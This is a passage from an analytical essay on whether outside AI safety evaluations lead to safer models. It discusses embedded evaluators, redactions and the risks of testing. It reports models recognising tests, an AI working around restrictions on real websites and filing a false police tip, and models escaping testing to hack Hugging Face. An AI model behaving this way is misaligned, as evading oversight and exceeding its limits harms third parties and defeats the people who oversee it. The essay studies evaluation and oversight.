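A citation in a system card is weak evidence that a test influenced the company's decisions, just as it is for a paper. The company publishes the card after deciding to release the model, and the card also includes tests that the model passed. Cards would be much more informative if they included what the company planned to do before it saw each important result and what it did afterwards.

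The funding is more concentrated among a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources than chance would produce. An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to judge it leniently. A small group of funders could also leave the same dangers untested everywhere. The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some ties.

Even when an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, it may not be clear who at the company has to act, or whether anyone does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

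### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises, which could reveal some of the decisions missing from the public record. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

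Embedded evaluations differ in length and purpose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

| Evaluator | Company | Access | A limit on what it can publish |
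|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, with internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Nothing based on talks with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts for six weeks | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

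Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily, but argued that the pilot fell short of the pledge.

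One benefit of embedding outside evaluators in an AI company is that they can examine a model earlier. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because it arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator can see how a model behaves in training and how staff respond to a warning.

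A register of findings would be the most useful record an embedded evaluator could keep for judging whether evaluations reduce harm. Each entry would give the date of the finding, what the company had planned before it, what the company changed, and whether the change still worked when retested. The register would distinguish a company that quietly fixes 70% of problems from one that fixes 14% and talks about all of them. The evaluator could publish the totals without describing the weaknesses, so the company would have little reason to redact them. A register would be a small addition to OpenAI's first assessments, which concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

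Without an agreement of that kind, an evaluator may see evidence but be unable to share it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. By contrast, METR stated in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

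*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that exit clauses in some review agreements could let a developer keep adverse findings from the public, so the public would learn only that a review took place. A study of published findings would then make the developer look better than it is.

People also disagree about what these evaluators are for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safety measures. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge which evaluators are good. Her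 approach would also help anyone tracing a safeguard to its source, because engineers can copy another company's method only if somebody has published the details.

### When testing does harm

Even a fairly accurate test can make people less safe if they trust it too much. Suppose a company has 100 new models, ten of which are dangerous. Without a test, it closely monitors all 100 and prevents 90% of the harm the ten would have done, so the remaining harm equals that of one unmonitored dangerous model. With a test that catches eight of the ten, the company withholds those eight and stops monitoring the rest because they passed. The two dangerous models that the test missed are now unmonitored, so they do twice as much harm as all ten did before. The company would have been right to use the test if it had also kept monitoring.

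This mistake is more likely when models can recognise tests, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that some models reason about how to respond strategically. Companies can also read too much into a good result. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological and hacking risks, where the models' scores often look strong.

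*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a broader objection. It argues that when leading experts warn of extinction and can't agree on how to make AI safe, companies should have to show that their models are safe. Evaluations, it says, shift the burden of proof to others, who have to show that the models are dangerous. The strength of this objection depends on what governments would have done without evaluators. Evaluations may have done serious harm if they gave governments an easier alternative to demanding proof of safety, but they didn't shift the burden if governments would have demanded nothing from companies anyway.

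Tests can also hurt people directly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

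Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the police site had marked the tip as spam. A more serious incident occurred when OpenAI models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face. Anyone calculating the net benefit of evaluations has to subtract the harm from such incidents, unless the models would have done the same things later when customers used them. In that case, the test may have revealed a problem while it was still small.

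Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less like real use, and may make them easier for a model to recognise as tests.

### Grades from test to harm

| Link | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test to finding | Strong | Outside testers published 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers |
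| Finding to decision | Moderate | Companies documented responses to 25 of 179 significant-risk findings, and Anthropic restricted Mythos. Nobody has counted the quiet fixes |
| Decision to safer product | Weak | The UK institute could not check OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5, and companies often update models without a new outside test |
| Safer product to user behaviour | Almost none | Attackers may have got similar help from other models while Mythos was restricted |
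| User behaviour to harm | Almost none | Nobody has shown that a particular test led to fewer victims |

In the best-documented cases, testers' results changed what a company did, which puts those evaluations at the second of Mayne's three levels, direct influence. Far more pieces of work on refusal training and jailbreak defences reach that level. For most of the 154 findings without a documented response, the public evidence supports only the minimalist claim that testers found a problem somebody could have fixed.
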